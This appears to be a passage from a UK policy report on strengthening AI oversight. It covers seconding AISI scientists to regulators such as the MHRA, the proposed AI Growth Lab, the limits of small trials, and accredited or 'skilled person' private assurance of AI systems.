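AISI could also lend its scientists to regulators for six months or a year. Suppose the MHRA is assessing a diagnostic assistant and the developer updates the underlying model. A scientist on loan could tell the assessors whether the update was likely to matter, which tests to ask for, and whether AISI had examined the new version.

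Lending AISI staff to regulators would help those that have powers but lack expertise, and it would be quick because nobody would have to recruit. Placing two people at each of the five main regulators would take ten of AISI's 100 or more technical staff, which is a lot for a small institute to give up in a month when three companies release new models.

There is little evidence about how well AISI could help a sector regulator such as the MHRA, which regulates medical products. The closest evidence comes from government cyber defence, where two pilots of frontier AI have helped find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities, according to the Cabinet Office. The pilots suggest that officials can get useful results from frontier AI on real systems, but finding faults in software is much easier to check than judging whether a medical product is safe. AISI's scientists also know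 more about hacking and pathogens than about detecting tumours. They would be most useful for questions about the underlying model, and the MHRA would still need its clinicians.

Developers have the best reason to object to AISI lending its scientists to regulators. They tell AISI about weaknesses voluntarily, and might say less if the scientist they told could soon be working for the ICO. AISI would need a rule that scientists on loan can use their skills and AISI's finished results, but not what a company told them informally.

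### Supervised trials

In October 2025 the government proposed an AI Growth Lab, in which companies could test AI products while ministers or regulators temporarily relaxed particular rules. It suggested starting with areas such as healthcare, transport and professional services. Some protections, including those for safety and workers' rights, would stay in place. The government had not decided whether to run the Lab centrally or let a lead regulator run each trial.

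The Lab is meant for rules written without AI in mind. If a rule requires a person to sign a form, a trial can show whether the signature protects anyone. The regulator also learns how the product behaves with real users, which helps with its lack of expertise. Regulators already learn this way, without suspending any rules, through the FCA's tests with banks and the MHRA's AI Airlock, where companies work through the evidence for new medical products with the regulator.

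Trials are small, though. Fewer than 20 firms were due to take part in the FCA's first two groups, out of about 42,000 that it regulates. Small trials can easily miss rare faults. Suppose a tool drops an allergy from one patient record in 5,000. A trial with 1,000 records has only an 18% chance of including at least one such mistake (1 − (4,999/5,000)^1,000). For a 95% chance, the trial would need about 15,000 records, and somebody would have to check them all. A regulator that relaxes a rule after a small, successful trial should therefore keep collecting reports of mistakes.

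Not every industry wants its rules relaxed. The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, replied that law firms mainly needed clarity about how existing rules apply to AI. If other professions feel the same, clear guidance would be a simpler remedy than a laboratory for suspending laws. Patients and workers worry that a temporary exemption will become permanent because a company has built a business on it.

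### Private assurance

If regulators cannot hire enough experts, companies can pay private firms to check their AI systems. The government counted 524 companies selling AI assurance in Britain in 2024, which together added about £1 billion to the economy. Many were general consultancies or technology companies, so the count overstates the number of specialist testers.

A buyer can't easily tell a good testing firm from a bad one. The usual answer is accreditation, in which an independent body checks that testers are competent. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service already does this for laboratories in Britain. AISI could supply the methods for testing AI. A firm would run agreed tests in Inspect, AISI's free testing software, and the accreditation service would check that it ran them properly. A hospital or regulator could then rely on the result without repeating the work.

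Accreditation needs a standard to check against, and for many AI risks nobody has agreed on one. In September 2025 the government therefore put off accreditation and started with a code of ethics and professional certification for individual assurers, along with an £11 million fund for new methods. In October 2026 it said it would give more details of its support for AI verification in the coming months.

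Peers have suggested ways to give private checks more legal weight. Under another of Clement-Jones's amendments, a company that met a recognised security standard would be treated as meeting the matching legal duty unless a regulator had reason to think otherwise. This would save regulators time, but it would also let companies use a weak standard as a legal defence. It would be premature for AI until tests better predict what happens in use.

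Whoever pays the tester may also influence the result. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to assess their products, and the agencies gave many bad mortgage investments their highest grade. Birt proposes a partial safeguard. His Office would require some organisations to have an annual independent audit of their cyber security, and would bar companies that sold such audits from its register of approved software suppliers. The audited organisation would still choose and pay its auditor, though. Only its board would see the full results, but the Office would hear in confidence about serious weaknesses.

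Financial regulation has a better model. The FCA can order a bank to pay for a report by an independent expert, known as a skilled person, and can choose the expert itself. The government has borrowed the term for its amendment on risky suppliers, under which a minister could require an essential service to appoint a skilled person. The minister would have to approve the choice and could use a list of candidates published by GCHQ. AISI could keep a similar list for AI. The MHRA could then order the maker of a diagnostic assistant to pay for tests by a firm on the list. It would not need to employ machine-learning specialists, though it would still need someone who could understand the report.
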